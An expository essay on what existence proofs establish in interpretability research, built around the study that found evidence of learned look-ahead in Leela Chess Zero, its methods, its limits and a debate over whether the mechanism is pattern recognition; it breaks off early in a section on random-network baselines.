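# Existence proofs in interpretability research: what finding a capability in one neural network establishes

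## Four kinds of claim that can be made from one network

Interpretability research studies what goes on inside trained neural networks. In this field, an existence proof is a demonstration that at least one network has a particular mechanism, meaning an internal computation that produces a behaviour. Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. For example, two chess programs may both find a winning knight move, one by calculating the opponent's reply and the other by matching the position to a familiar pattern. An observer could not tell from the move alone which program used which method.

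In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether a neural network learns to use heuristics or look-ahead. A heuristic is a rule that picks an answer from features of the present situation without working out consequences. For example, a network might learn to play knight forks (a knight attacking two pieces at once) purely because of their shape on the board. Look-ahead means representing future moves along a line of play and using them to choose the present move. The researchers studied Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess engine that explores future positions with a conventional search program wrapped around a neural network. They examined only the network, which takes in one position and gives a probability for each legal move. They concluded that in some positions the network does look ahead, and they called their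 findings "an existence proof of learned look-ahead in neural networks". They also stressed that this happened "in the wild", meaning in a network that its developers had trained to play chess well rather than to exhibit look-ahead.

The question "Do neural networks learn look-ahead?" could be about one network, all networks, some share of networks, or how dependably a single network does it. The table separates these readings. *K* stands for a kind of network (here, networks trained to play chess), *M(n)* means that network *n* has the mechanism, *U(n, x)* means that *n* uses it on input *x*, and *W(n, c)* means that under condition *c* the mechanism in *n* still works and still determines the output. The 40% figures are invented.

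| Claim | Formal statement | In chess | What proves it | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | ∃*n* ∈ *K*: *M(n)* | At least one chess network looks ahead | One sound case | Only an examination of every network in *K* |
| Universal, positive | ∀*n* ∈ *K*: *M(n)* | Every chess network looks ahead | Only an examination of every network in *K* | One network that does not look ahead |
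| Universal, negative | ∀*n* ∈ *K*: ¬*M(n)* | No chess network looks ahead | Only an examination of every network in *K* | One network that looks ahead |
| Prevalence across networks | Share of *K* with *M(n)* = *p* | 40% of chess networks look ahead | A full count or, within a margin of error, a random sample of networks | A count or sample with a clearly different share |
| Prevalence within one network | Share of inputs *x* in a set *D* with *U(n, x)* = *q* | Leela looks ahead in 40% of positions | A full count or, within a margin of error, a random sample of positions | A count or sample with a clearly different share |
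| Robustness | ∀*c* ∈ *C*: *W(n, c)* | Leela still looks ahead, and look-ahead still decides the move, under every condition in *C* | A pass under every condition in *C* | One condition under which it fails |

### Why one case settles some claims and not others

The first three rows follow an old pattern in the philosophy of science. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Karl Popper (1959) compared the universal statement "all ravens are black" with the existential statement "there are black ravens". Denying a universal statement amounts to asserting an existential one. For example, "not all ravens are black" means "there is a raven that is not black". Experience can settle each kind of statement in only one direction. A single black raven verifies "there are black ravens", but no number of failed searches can falsify it, because neither kind of statement is limited in space or time and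 "we cannot search the whole world". A single white raven falsifies "all ravens are black", but for the same reason no number of black ravens can verify it.

Suppose a team examines fifty chess networks and finds look-ahead in none of them. This doesn't disprove the claim that some chess network looks ahead, since a fifty-first might, and the team's tools might have missed look-ahead in the first fifty. If the team found look-ahead in all fifty, the claim that every chess network looks ahead would still be unproven, because a fifty-first might not.

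Popper traced this asymmetry to the way scientists test statements. The two kinds of statement are logically symmetrical, since each is the negation of the other, but scientists test them against observations of single things at particular places. Such an observation can verify a "there is" statement or contradict an "all are" statement, but it can never contradict the first or verify the second.

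Popper also concluded that an isolated existential statement is not empirical science, because nobody can falsify it. It has to be tied to something more specific. Chemists looked in vain for element 72, hafnium, until Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory and gave them something definite to look for. "Some network somewhere looks ahead" is as unhelpful as "element 72 exists somewhere". Jenner and colleagues tested a more specific hypothesis, that Leela stores information about future moves on the squares those moves involve. That hypothesis could easily have been wrong, in which case the general existence claim would have lost this support but would not have been refuted.

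An existence proof in interpretability is strong empirical evidence about one case, so "proof" is a generous word for it. A mathematician's existence proof derives the existence of an object from axioms, and if the steps are valid, no later experiment can undo it. The first word of the Leela paper's title is "Evidence". Popper had the same reservation about counterexamples. He held that a single genuine counter-instance logically refutes a universal statement, but that accepting an observation as a genuine counter-instance is a decision, which he likened to a jury's verdict because it is reached by rules, on evidence, and is open to revision (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Karl Popper*). In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write that researchers in the field have commonly mistaken hypotheses for conclusions, and they point to convincing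 interpretations that later turned out to be false.

Prevalence claims are different because a single case barely constrains them. One network that looks ahead rules out only a share of exactly zero. A prevalence claim is also meaningless without a specified population. Jenner and colleagues studied difficult puzzles and said explicitly that they were not claiming look-ahead in every position, so a share measured on their puzzles would not be a share of ordinary chess positions. A prevalence claim also requires a definition of what counts as using the mechanism. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define behavioural coverage as the fraction of inputs on which interfering with the identified parts of a network changes its performance by at least some minimum amount, τ. Raising τ can only lower this fraction or leave it unchanged, so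 two teams with the same data and different thresholds could report quite different shares.

A robustness claim has the same form as a universal claim but covers conditions instead of networks. One failure refutes it, and successful tests prove it only for the conditions tested. The claim "Leela's look-ahead is robust" should therefore name its conditions, such as unusual openings or positions with an extra queen. In a failure, the look-ahead may break down, or it may work correctly while a heuristic determines the move instead. Barez and colleagues propose a related test for language models, in which researchers reword an input without changing its meaning and check whether interfering with the same parts of the model still has the same effect.

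### What is inside a trained network

All of these claims are about the inside of a neural network, which is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers called parameters. The Leela network has 109 million. A training run starts with random parameter values, feeds the network examples, and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to bring the outputs closer to the desired ones. A number called the seed fixes the random choices, and two runs that differ only in their seed can produce different networks. Developers design this process but not the network it produces, and as Sharkey and colleagues note, they almost never understand the mechanisms the network has learned. Researchers therefore have to search the trained network for evidence of look-ahead.

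Leela's network is a transformer, the same general design that underlies today's chatbots. A transformer cuts its input into pieces and keeps a list of numbers for each one. In a language model the pieces are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to explain these methods to non-experts, mentions one model that splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. In Leela the pieces are the 64 squares of the board. The network has a series of stages called layers, 15 in Leela, and each layer updates every list. The list for one piece at one layer is called an activation. In Leela each activation is 768 numbers long, and one can look up a specific one, such as the activation on square h4 after layer 10.

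An attention head is a component within a layer that moves information between parts of the input. For every pair of squares, it computes a weight that sets how much information passes from one to the other. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, and Leela has 360 heads. Leela's heads can move information between any two squares, whereas heads in a typical language model can only move it from earlier tokens to later ones. The other main component of a layer transforms the numbers at each square separately.

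### Interfering with a network: patching and ablation

A researcher can record all of these numbers and change any of them during the calculation, but they come without labels. Lincroft and colleagues divide the available methods into those that observe the internal state, which show what a network represents, and those that alter it, which show what the network uses.

Activation patching is one of the methods that alter a network. It replaces part of the network's internal state with the state from another input. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a language model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". The researcher first runs the model on a similar sentence about the Eiffel Tower and saves the activations, then reruns the Colosseum sentence, overwriting the activation at one layer and one word with a saved one. When Lincroft and colleagues copied over the activation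 at the word "Tower" from layer 20, the model answered "Paris", so something in that activation was enough to change the answer. In practice, researchers repeat the procedure over many layers, positions and pairs of sentences to map which parts of the internal state the output depends on.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that patching only finds the parts of a network that deal with the difference between the two inputs, so the choice of the second input determines what the experiment can detect. Swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre locates the parts that handle landmarks, while swapping the English sentence for an Italian one about the same building locates the parts that handle language. The results also hold only for the sort of inputs tested. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language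 Models*, found that different metrics and different ways of corrupting the input could lead to different interpretations.

The direction of the copying also matters. In a toy example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a network completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and then a single neuron (one number in the network's internal state) responds to the combination and produces "Prize". If a researcher runs the network on the intact phrase and patches in activations from random words at either the head or the neuron, the network loses the answer, so both are necessary. If the researcher instead runs it on random words and patches in activations from the intact phrase, restoring the neuron brings back "Prize", but restoring the head does not, because the word "Peace" is still missing. Only the neuron is sufficient by itself, so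 a researcher who ran only the second experiment would miss the head.

Ablation is a cruder method that removes part of the internal state, usually by setting it to zero, to see what breaks. For example, a language model should complete "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Researchers have found attention heads that help supply the name, and zeroing one of them weakens the model's preference for the right answer. The effect is smaller than one might expect because backup heads that normally don't contribute to the task partly compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup made up for about 70% of the loss. A small effect from ablation is therefore poor evidence that a component was not contributing. A large effect can also mislead, since zeroing an activation removes everything it carried, relevant or not, and can push the network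 into a state it never reaches in normal operation.

Barez and colleagues measure the necessity of a part as one minus the ratio of the network's performance without it to its performance intact. They recommend comparing the result with the damage from removing randomly chosen parts of the same size, and checking whether unrelated behaviours also suffer. If the random removals do just as much damage, the experiment has not shown that this part is special.

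### Reading a network: probes

A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to read one piece of information from a network's activations, without changing the network. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of testing whether the first layer of an English–French translation model carries information about the input's language. Researchers train a probe to answer "English" or "French" from that layer's activations. If the probe's error falls low enough, the layer carries the information, because the error would otherwise stay high.

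A successful probe does not establish that the network uses the information the probe finds. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats it as settled that probing measures whether information is available, not whether it has a causal role. Sharkey and colleagues go further and recommend using probes only to generate hypotheses, since a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output. The probe may also compute the feature itself. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, relays the worry that a complex probe may infer features that the network never uses, which is one reason researchers prefer simple probes. As another safeguard, Jenner and colleagues trained the same probe on a copy of Leela with random parameters to see how much worse it did.

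Look-ahead, as defined above, requires that the network represent a future move and use it to choose the present one. A good probe is evidence only of representation, because a network could encode a future move in a form the probe can read and still choose its present move by pattern matching. Evidence of use has to come from patching or ablation, but neither method alone shows that the information it altered was a future move rather than some other fact about the same square.

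## Showing that one network looks ahead

Leela's network was a good one to test for look-ahead because it plays strong chess even without the search program it normally runs with. On the chess website Lichess, an account running a slightly smaller network than the one Jenner and colleagues studied, once per position and with no search, reached a rating above 2600. That is below the best human players but far above most amateurs. Human players and hand-written chess programs have to look ahead to play that well, so either the network does something similar or its heuristics are extraordinarily good.

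The 15-layer network scores a move using only the final activations on two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on (the target square). This suggested that it might store future moves on their own squares too.

Two facts about the network's training are relevant to the claim that look-ahead arose "in the wild". First, its developers trained it to reproduce the results of searches by an earlier Leela model, so the training rewarded answers that normally take calculation but did not specify how to reach them. Second, Jenner and colleagues studied a slightly modified version of the released network. The released network takes the last eight positions of the game as input, which would have made it awkward to alter a position for an experiment, so they trained it a little further until it behaved the same with or without this history. The modified network matched the original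 in strength, and some attention heads that they had already examined seemed to have the same functions as before, although they call this check anecdotal.

### Choosing positions where look-ahead should matter

The experiments used chess puzzles. In one, White moves a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook from d4 to h4. The rook move is the third, counting each player's turn as one move. A player who looked only at the present position might dismiss the knight move as giving away a piece. If the network looks ahead, it should represent the rook's arrival on h4 while scoring the knight move, and the score should depend on that representation.

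Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with a single winning first move and a recorded best line of play. They kept only puzzles with lines of at least three moves, then filtered them using Leela and a much weaker network, Little Demon 2, which has 390,000 parameters. They discarded a puzzle if the weak network gave more than 10% probability to any of the solver's moves, since simple heuristics could probably find such a move. They also discarded it if Leela gave less than 50% to any of the solver's moves, because they were looking for one specific future line inside the network, and when Leela fails a puzzle it could be following any of many wrong lines. They also required the weak network to give at least 50% to the opponent's reply. If the opponent had two good replies, the solver's next move would depend on which one the opponent chose, and there would be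 no single third move to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained, 2.5% of the original set.

Jenner and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting a few puzzles by hand, and say they did not tune the procedure on interpretability results. In a blog post, they add that their early results on the unfiltered puzzles were noisy, often with small effects, and that discarding the puzzles the weak network could solve made the results "instantly cleaner". So the early noise seems to have influenced the decision to filter, even if it did not determine the thresholds. This barely weakens an existence claim, because one sound case is enough however long it took to find, and a result based on 22,500 puzzles is unlikely to be a fluke. But it would matter a great deal for a claim about how often Leela looks ahead.

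The filter also skewed the puzzles towards sacrifices. In 83% of the final set, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures the piece that just moved there. The effects were generally much stronger in these positions than in the remaining 17%, and Jenner and colleagues suggest that some of the components they found may specialise in sacrifices.

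### Altering a position so that only the strong network changes its move

The result of activation patching depends on the second position, which supplies the copied activations. When the researchers used another puzzle from their set for this position, many parts of the network seemed important, so the experiment didn't single out any of them.

The researchers wanted a small change to the board that would spoil the winning move for a reason visible only a few moves later. For each puzzle, they automatically generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving another piece to an empty square. They kept a candidate only if it brought Leela's probability for the formerly winning move below 10%. They rejected it if the weak network's score for that move also fell noticeably, which tended to happen when the change was crude, such as a new enemy pawn attacking the square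 where the piece would land. They also rejected changes that made the position much better for the solver, such as putting the opponent's queen where the solver could take it, since Leela would then switch moves simply because a better one had appeared. From the remaining candidates, they took the one that changed the weak network's output least.

In the example puzzle, the altered square is h6, on the file where the rook gives checkmate. The knight can still go to g6 and the pawn can still take it, so the alteration has little effect on a network that scores the knight move by its immediate features. It has a larger effect on a network that represents the checkmate, because the knight move no longer leads to it.

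With this procedure, the experiment targets whatever makes Leela better than the weak network. That could be look-ahead, but it could also be a larger stock of memorised patterns, and we cannot tell which from the choice of altered positions.

### Patching one square at a time

Jenner and colleagues ran Leela on each puzzle, replaced the activation on one square after one layer with the activation from the altered position, and recorded how far the network's support for the winning move fell. They repeated this for every square and every layer.

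In the early layers, the altered square (h6 in the example) had the largest effect. The researchers expected this because the two positions differ only there and the difference has not yet spread. In the last layers, the first move's target square, g6, had the largest effect, which they also expected because the network computes the knight move's score partly from that square. But in the middle layers, the third move's target square, h4, became unusually important, although nothing in the network's design required it.

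They measured the effects in log odds. If a move has probability *p*, its log odds are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Patching the third move's target square in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average. For a move that starts at 50%, the conversion back to a probability goes as follows:

- The odds before patching are 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, so the log odds are ln 1 = 0.
- After patching, the log odds are 0 − 1.88 = −1.88.
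- The new odds are e^(−1.88) ≈ 0.153.
- The new probability is 0.153 / (1 + 0.153) ≈ 0.13, or 13%.

A reduction of 1.88 in log odds always divides the odds by about 6.6, but the drop in probability depends on the starting point. A move that started at 90% would fall to about 58%.

For comparison, the researchers took the most influential square in each puzzle from the 61 that remain after excluding the altered square and the target squares of the first and third moves. The average reduction was 0.55, enough to take a move from 50% to about 37%. This comparison is demanding because the hypothesis fixes the third move's square in advance, while the comparison square is whichever of the 61 has the largest effect in each puzzle. The third move's square still has more than three times the effect.

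Jenner and colleagues had guessed that the network stores future moves on the squares that pieces leave or land on, but it seems to use mainly the landing squares, and they don't know why. They also don't know why the squares of the opponent's move matter so little. They suggest that the reply is usually obvious in these puzzles, or that hiding the opponent's best reply from the network doesn't make it rate the first move lower. They write in the blog post that patching was one of their early experiments and that the importance of the third move's square surprised them. This result therefore did as much to suggest the detailed hypothesis as to test it, so the evidence for that hypothesis has to come more from the later experiments.

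Patching alone shows only that Leela's choice of the knight move depends on some information on h4. That information might concern the future rook move, or it might be another fact about h4 that matters in this position.

### Following information between squares

If the network represents the rook's arrival on h4, that information has to reach g6, where it can affect the score of the knight move. Only attention heads can carry it there, so the researchers patched the output of each head in turn. L12H12, the twelfth head in the twelfth layer, had a much larger average effect than any other.

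In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of L12H12's 4,096 attention weights was the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square. If the largest weight fell on a random pair of squares, this would happen in about 0.02% of puzzles.

A large weight doesn't guarantee that the information matters, so Jenner and colleagues set this single weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the winning move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 18% or less. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. The network has about 1.5 million attention weights, and it is hard to see why this one should matter so much unless the network uses information from the third move's square.

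The patching results also fit with L12H12 moving information in layer 12 from the third move's square to the first move's square. The third move's square matters most around layers 10 and 11, and the first move's square matters most after layer 12.

The result has two weaknesses. The effect was above 1.5 in somewhat more than 10% of puzzles, so it was smaller or absent in the rest. Jenner and colleagues think other heads may carry the same information in those puzzles, but the experiment doesn't show that they do. The comparison also reverses in the 17% of puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move. In those puzzles, removing the other 4,095 weights did more damage than removing the single one, and L12H12 may have a different function. The evidence from this head therefore comes mainly from sacrifices.

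Another experiment examined the consequences of the third move. Some of Leela's heads have attention weights that resemble the legal moves of one type of piece. A "knight head", for example, mostly connects squares a knight's move apart. The researchers identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads by looking at the weights in random positions. They suspected that the network uses these heads partly to compute what a piece could do after a future move.

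To keep the network from working out what a rook on h4 would attack in the example puzzle, one would set to zero all the weights that carry information out of h4 in the rook heads, except the weight for d4, where the rook comes from. The network could then still represent the rook's move to h4 but would have trouble working out that it gives checkmate. The actual experiment used only puzzles whose lines continue beyond the third move, so that the third move had further consequences to work out.

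In 60% of those puzzles, this reduced the log odds of the best move by at least 1.5. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues blocked information from the same square in heads for other types of piece and, separately, information from a random square. Neither did much damage, which counts against the explanation that any interference of this size would hurt the network. However, the 60% figure covers only part of the dataset, because most of the puzzles give the solver just two moves and so end at the third move. The piece heads probably also do simpler work unrelated to future moves.

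These ablations show that information from the third move's square affects the network's decision, and they trace a route by which it does so. Whether the information is about a future move is still a matter of interpretation.

### Reading the third move from the activations

The probe addresses this gap directly. Jenner and colleagues trained it to say where the third move would land, using only Leela's activations on the original position. They based its design on L12H12. For every square *y*, the probe compares the activation *h*(*y*) with the activation *h*(*t*) on the first move's target square *t*, and computes a score:

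score(*y*) = (*U h*(*y*)) · (*V h*(*t*)) + *c*

The probe learns the constant *c* and the tables of numbers *U* and *V*. The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the 64 scores into probabilities. In the example, a good probe should give h4 the highest probability when *t* is g6. A second probe of the same design then predicts which square the piece comes from.

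The researchers trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the other 30%. Accuracy mostly rose from layer to layer and peaked after layer 12, where the probe correctly identified the third move's target square in 92% of puzzles. The same kind of probe reached 15% on the copy of Leela with random parameters. Guessing a square at random would succeed less than 2% of the time, so a probe can evidently learn a little from the layout of the pieces alone, but the rest of the 92% depends on something Leela learned in training.

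This baseline is limited because a random network has no useful chess features, whereas a trained one may represent which squares a rook can reach or an enemy piece guards. A probe might combine such facts about the current position into a good guess about the third move, even if the network itself never does.

In episode 38.3 of the podcast AXRP (2024), Erik Jenner, the paper's lead author, said that the probing result alone would be very suggestive but hard to interpret, and that he would worry about any claim about the mechanism based on it. He also described an attempt to connect the probe to the network's choice of move. Subtracting the direction the probe had found from the activations often made Leela play worse, but so did other changes. The team had no experiment in which adding a direction from the probe made the network choose a different move. Such an experiment would have shown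 that the network uses the same representation that the probe reads.

### Why the three lines are stronger together

The probe is evidence that the network represents a future move, and patching and ablation are evidence that it uses that information. Look-ahead explains why the third move's square matters so much, why a single connection from that square to the first move's square can decide the output, and why the activations on those same squares reveal where the third move will land. Someone who rejects look-ahead would need a separate explanation for each result.

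The experiments also all point to the third move's target square and to the same part of the network. The square is most important around layers 10 and 11, the head that moves its information is in layer 12, and the probe is most accurate just after that layer.

However, all three results come from one network and one set of filtered puzzles, and the probe's design is based on the attention head, so they are not independent. If Leela can recognise multi-move patterns without working through the moves, that could produce all three results, so their agreement doesn't settle this objection.

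The effects also vary a lot from puzzle to puzzle. On AXRP, Jenner said that some puzzles showed essentially no effect even after filtering. The team looked at some of these and found reasons why an effect might be missing, but he conceded that readers might not be convinced. Where there was an effect, it was often large. A very small intervention could lower the probability of the best move from 50% or 60% to around 10%, while a change of the same size at a random place in the network did nothing. An existence claim can still hold when many puzzles show no effect, provided the interpretation is right for some of the others.

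### The authors' own limitations

One of the four main limitations Jenner and colleagues list is that they do not describe precisely how the network carries out look-ahead. Leela might start from an attractive checkmate and work back to the move that prepares it, or it might consider what would follow each possible first move. Their experiments are consistent with both. A fuller description would have provided further evidence of look-ahead, because it would have led to more detailed predictions that could fail.

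The team also followed a single line of play in each puzzle, so they do not claim that Leela searches. The blog post gives an example of looking ahead without searching. A network could examine one promising line and, if it turned out badly, fall back on a safe-looking move without examining that move, so it would never compare lines. The team did try a few puzzles with two different ways to start a checkmate. Blocking one left the network's estimate of its winning chances high, while blocking both lowered it, as one would expect if the network had kept track of both. They did not test this systematically. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*, later reported evidence that the same network considers several sequences of moves.

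The other two limitations concern scope. The puzzles are unusually complex, and researchers would have to find out how Leela combines look-ahead with simpler heuristics to understand its play in ordinary positions. Chess may also favour look-ahead more than most tasks do, so Jenner and colleagues say their results allow no immediate conclusions about language models.

In an appendix, they caution that unknown systematic errors might be far larger than the statistical errors, which are tiny because there are so many puzzles (±0.04 on the figure of 1.88, for example). The narrow margin means that a second sample of similar puzzles would give nearly the same average, but it doesn't support interpreting that average as evidence of look-ahead.

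### The conference version and later repetition

Jenner and colleagues posted the paper in June 2024, and a revised version appeared at the NeurIPS conference the same year. The network has two outputs, a "policy" that gives a probability for each move and a "value" that estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. In the June abstract, they claimed look-ahead only in the policy network, but in the conference abstract they extended the claim to "the policy and value network". To support this, they repeated the patching and ablation experiments and measured the change in the estimated chance of winning. The results were similar, except that one additional head, in layer 14, was very important for the value. They had expected similar results because the two outputs share almost all of the network's computation. The new results therefore extend the claim to another output, but the evidence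 still comes from a single network.

Jenner and colleagues also changed the wording of their conclusion, from "existence proof" in June to "clear evidence" in the conference abstract. The conclusion is still an existence claim, as is the headline on their conference poster, "Transformers can learn to implement look-ahead in a single forward pass". A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output.

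*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) has since repeated all three analyses on the same network, building on the original code. Its probe reached 90% on 23,601 solved puzzles.

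## Checking that the finding is look-ahead and not pattern recognition

An existence claim can be wrong even when every measurement behind it is right, because researchers may have misdescribed what they measured. Jenner and colleagues showed that information on h4, where the rook will give checkmate, affects whether Leela plays the knight move now. Calling this look-ahead is a further step, and p.b., a user of the discussion forum LessWrong, objected to it in the comments on the team's blog post.

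On p.b.'s reading, Leela recognises multi-move patterns, which include conditions on where pieces can go later. Early in training, a network might learn that sacrificing a knight on g6 is often good when the black king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers the king's escape square on g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. It would sometimes play the sacrifice when it doesn't work, and with more examples it would learn the exceptions. For instance, the sacrifice fails if a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, or if a black knight on g2 guards h4. Eventually the network would have learned a long list of conditions under which the sacrifice wins.

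Such a network would also need information about h4, because one of its conditions is that the rook can safely land there. Patching h4 would make it less confident in the knight move, some attention head would have to carry the information from h4 to g6, and a probe could learn to pick out h4 as the square that matters. The choice of altered position doesn't distinguish the two readings either. In the example puzzle, the researchers altered h6, and a piece on h6 is the kind of exception that p.b.'s pattern would include. The objection is that these methods cannot separate the two readings "even in principle". Any network that gets such positions right must contain this information somewhere, and the dispute is about how the network arrives at it.

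### What each reading predicts for unfamiliar positions

The two readings make different predictions about positions unlike any in the training data. Suppose Leela's training data included no games in which a bishop blocks a rook's checkmate on the h-file. As p.b. grants, a pattern-recognising network might still compute that the bishop on d2 can reach h6. But its training would not have connected that fact to the knight move, so it would wrongly sacrifice the knight. A network that looks ahead would follow the line to the rook's check, find that the bishop can block it, and reject the sacrifice.

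Jenner replied that he sees a continuous spectrum between pattern recognition and look-ahead. A network could learn the pattern for these exact squares, or also for the mirror image with the king on a8. It could learn more generally that the pawn on h7 doesn't really protect g6, because capturing there would expose the king, and apply this to other pieces landing on g6. It could learn about blocking bishops for checkmates on h4 only, for the whole h-file, or for rook checkmates anywhere. At the far end is a pure search algorithm, whose success depends only on how many moves it has to examine. He added that humans don't play like that either. He guessed that Leela is somewhere in the middle, and cited the attention heads as evidence that it uses some of the same machinery across a broad range of positions.

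In reply, p.b. argued that the objection holds without a sharp boundary, as long as some part of the spectrum is clearly pattern recognition and still produces the same measurements. p.b. proposed a thought experiment in which a network is trained to give both the best move and a verdict on whether there is a forced checkmate, but one tactical motif is left out of the training examples for the verdict. The network still learns to play the motif's moves. A network that looks ahead can follow those moves to the end and find the checkmate, but one that relies on patterns should miss it, because no training example labelled this motif as checkmate.

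Jenner expected the verdict to be right for a narrow motif even without look-ahead. He thought this was also plausible for a broad motif if the two outputs shared most of the network's computation. If he is right, a correct verdict would not prove look-ahead, because shared features could also explain it.

### A test on composed chess problems

Later in 2024, p.b. ran a related test on Leela itself, using both of its outputs. If Leela chooses the first move of a forced checkmate because look-ahead found the checkmate, its value output should show a very high chance of winning. If it chooses the move because the position resembles a familiar pattern, the value output might show only a moderate chance.

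The test started with 193,704 problems from the website of Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition. People compose these problems by hand, usually to make the solution hard to guess, and the positions look rather different from those in real games. After discarding problems with made-up rules and checking the solutions with the chess engine Stockfish, p.b. had 54,424 left. In many of them, White is so far ahead that the challenge is to win quickly, which Leela's developers never trained it to do. So p.b. kept only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move, of which 1,274 were forced checkmates in fewer than ten moves.

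Leela chose the right first move in just over half of the 1,895 problems. It solved deeper checkmates more often than shallow ones, whereas humans and search programs generally find deeper ones harder. Its estimated chance of winning was around 40% for the checkmates it solved, regardless of depth, and about 30% for the ones it missed. The estimates also fell as White got further behind in material. When White was far enough behind, the average estimate was zero even in problems Leela had solved, although White was winning in all of them.

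In p.b.'s view, Leela recognises several tactical motifs that might combine into an attack, without working out whether they do. Someone who had seen the checkmate would be confident of winning and would ignore the piece count.

The result about depth is the weakest part of this evidence. As p.b. points out, composers of short problems have fewer moves to show something beautiful, so they probably make the first move more surprising. A network that does look ahead could therefore also do worse on short problems, so the result doesn't favour either look-ahead or pattern recognition.

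Leela's estimated winning chances are harder to reconcile with look-ahead, especially in the shortest problems. In a mate in two, checkmate comes on the third move, counting both players' moves, and the main experiments of Jenner and colleagues looked that far ahead. A network that had followed the line to that point should be almost certain of winning. The 40% average also doesn't seem to include a large group of problems in which Leela was certain, because p.b. found that the estimates were distributed similarly for solved and unsolved problems.

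Jenner's explanation was that these problems are so hard that Leela often gets the first move right by luck. A move can look natural for reasons unrelated to why it wins. He noted that his team had guarded against this by discarding puzzles in which the weak network also found the first move. p.b. had considered the same filter but decided against it because critics could then say that the problems had been selected for being hard for networks.

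Jenner and p.b. were closer on how much look-ahead contributes. Jenner thought it quite plausible that only a small part of Leela's strength comes from look-ahead, but he disagreed with p.b.'s claim that a substantial contribution "can be ruled out", because the chess problems p.b. used were also a narrow selection. p.b. concedes in the post that the results would also fit a mixture in which Leela relies mostly on pattern recognition and look-ahead occasionally helps.

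In their conference paper, Jenner and colleagues disabled L12H12, the head that carries information from the third move's square. The network's estimated log odds of winning fell by 0.49 on average, enough to take an estimate from 50% to 38%. So the value output does depend on this information in their puzzles. Both sides could be right about the chess positions they studied, but recognizing a multi-move pattern could also produce this result.

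### What the exchange settles

The test on composed problems barely weakens the existence claim, because averages over those positions can't show that Leela never looks ahead. The test is evidence against the much stronger claim that look-ahead explains most of Leela's success at chess problems, but Jenner and colleagues never made that claim.

The test leaves open whether the mechanism should count as look-ahead. In their exchange, Jenner and p.b. looked for an experiment whose result they would predict differently. One idea from p.b. was to retrain Leela on helpmates, problems in which both players cooperate to reach checkmate. A general look-ahead procedure should transfer to them easily, whereas most stored patterns would be useless. Jenner expected Leela to learn helpmates faster than a new network would, but mainly because of something closer to pattern recognition, so he and p.b. would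 not clearly disagree about the result. He also expected that most of Leela's parameters store knowledge and patterns. Much of their remaining disagreement is therefore about the definition of look-ahead.

### Look-ahead, search and weaker definitions

On AXRP, Jenner said that the team would ideally have found a clear search tree inside Leela but "had to settle for something much broader". He said they chose their definition of look-ahead mainly because it described what they could show.

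The published experiments covered only one line per puzzle, so they couldn't show search, which also requires comparing lines. *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* later investigated search. The table lists five claims from weakest to strongest, and a network that satisfies one claim also satisfies every claim above it.

| Claim | What it adds to the row above | Evidence in Leela |
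|---|---|---|
| Future squares matter | Information on a future move's square affects the present move | Patching and ablation |
| Look-ahead | The information represents the future move itself | The probe, together with patching and ablation |
| Search | The network compares several lines | A few informal tests, and Cruz's later work |
| General search | The comparison also works for unfamiliar patterns | None so far |
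| Retargetable search | Someone could change the goal, and the same search would pursue the new one | None, and Jenner thinks it unlikely |

Proving a claim in a lower row also proves the claims above it, but not the other way round. More networks satisfy the higher claims, so those claims are easier to prove but give less information about any network that satisfies them. The claim in the first row is almost guaranteed to hold for a network that solves these puzzles, since the right move depends on what can happen on h4.

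The stronger claims would also have more important consequences. In the blog post, Jenner writes that the usual safety concerns about learned search apply to retargetable search, which has an explicit goal that someone could find or replace. Leela could search without any representation of the goal of winning. In the comments, he adds that his team's results don't show whether Leela is really trying to win or is pursuing another objective that usually coincides with winning.

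Whether p.b.'s reading conflicts with the team's also depends on the definition of look-ahead. A pattern that includes "the rook can go to h4 next" arguably represents a future move, and the network uses it to choose the present one. On the broadest interpretation of the team's definition, the network p.b. describes therefore looks ahead. For p.b., look-ahead means going through the positions that would arise and assessing them, and the experiments don't show that Leela does this. It is therefore much safer to say that Leela's choice depends on information about a specific future move than to say that Leela calculates.

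### Comparing the result with random networks

Some findings fail earlier, because the method would have found something in any network. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analyses of the time found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analyses tested a very large number of small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some regions passed by chance.

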